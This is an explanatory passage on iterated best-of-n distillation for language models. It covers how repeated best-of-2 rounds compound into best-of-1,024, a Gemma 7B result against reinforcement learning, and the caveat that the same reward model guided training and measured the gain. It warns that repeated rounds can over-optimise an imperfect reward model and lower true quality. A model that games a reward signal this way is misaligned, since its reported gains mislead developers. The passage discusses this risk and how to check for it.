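As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, a single round of distillation can make the policy only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting policy. In the summarisation experiments by Sessa and colleagues, the reward levelled off sooner for smaller n, but it kept rising when they distilled again with the improved policy as the new starting point.

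Each perfect round of best-of-2 distillation doubles the effective number of samples, because the best of two responses, each already the best of two, is the best of four. Three such rounds therefore equal best-of-8, and ten equal best-of-1,024. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, a refined version of this method achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning with any of four penalty strengths. But the same reward model both guided the training and measured the gain.

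Repeated distillation can optimize against an imperfect reward model far enough to lower true quality, even if best-of-8 showed a real improvement. A developer planning ten rounds of best-of-2 distillation would need to check the reward model at values of n near 1,000, or test the policy with a trusted evaluator after each round.
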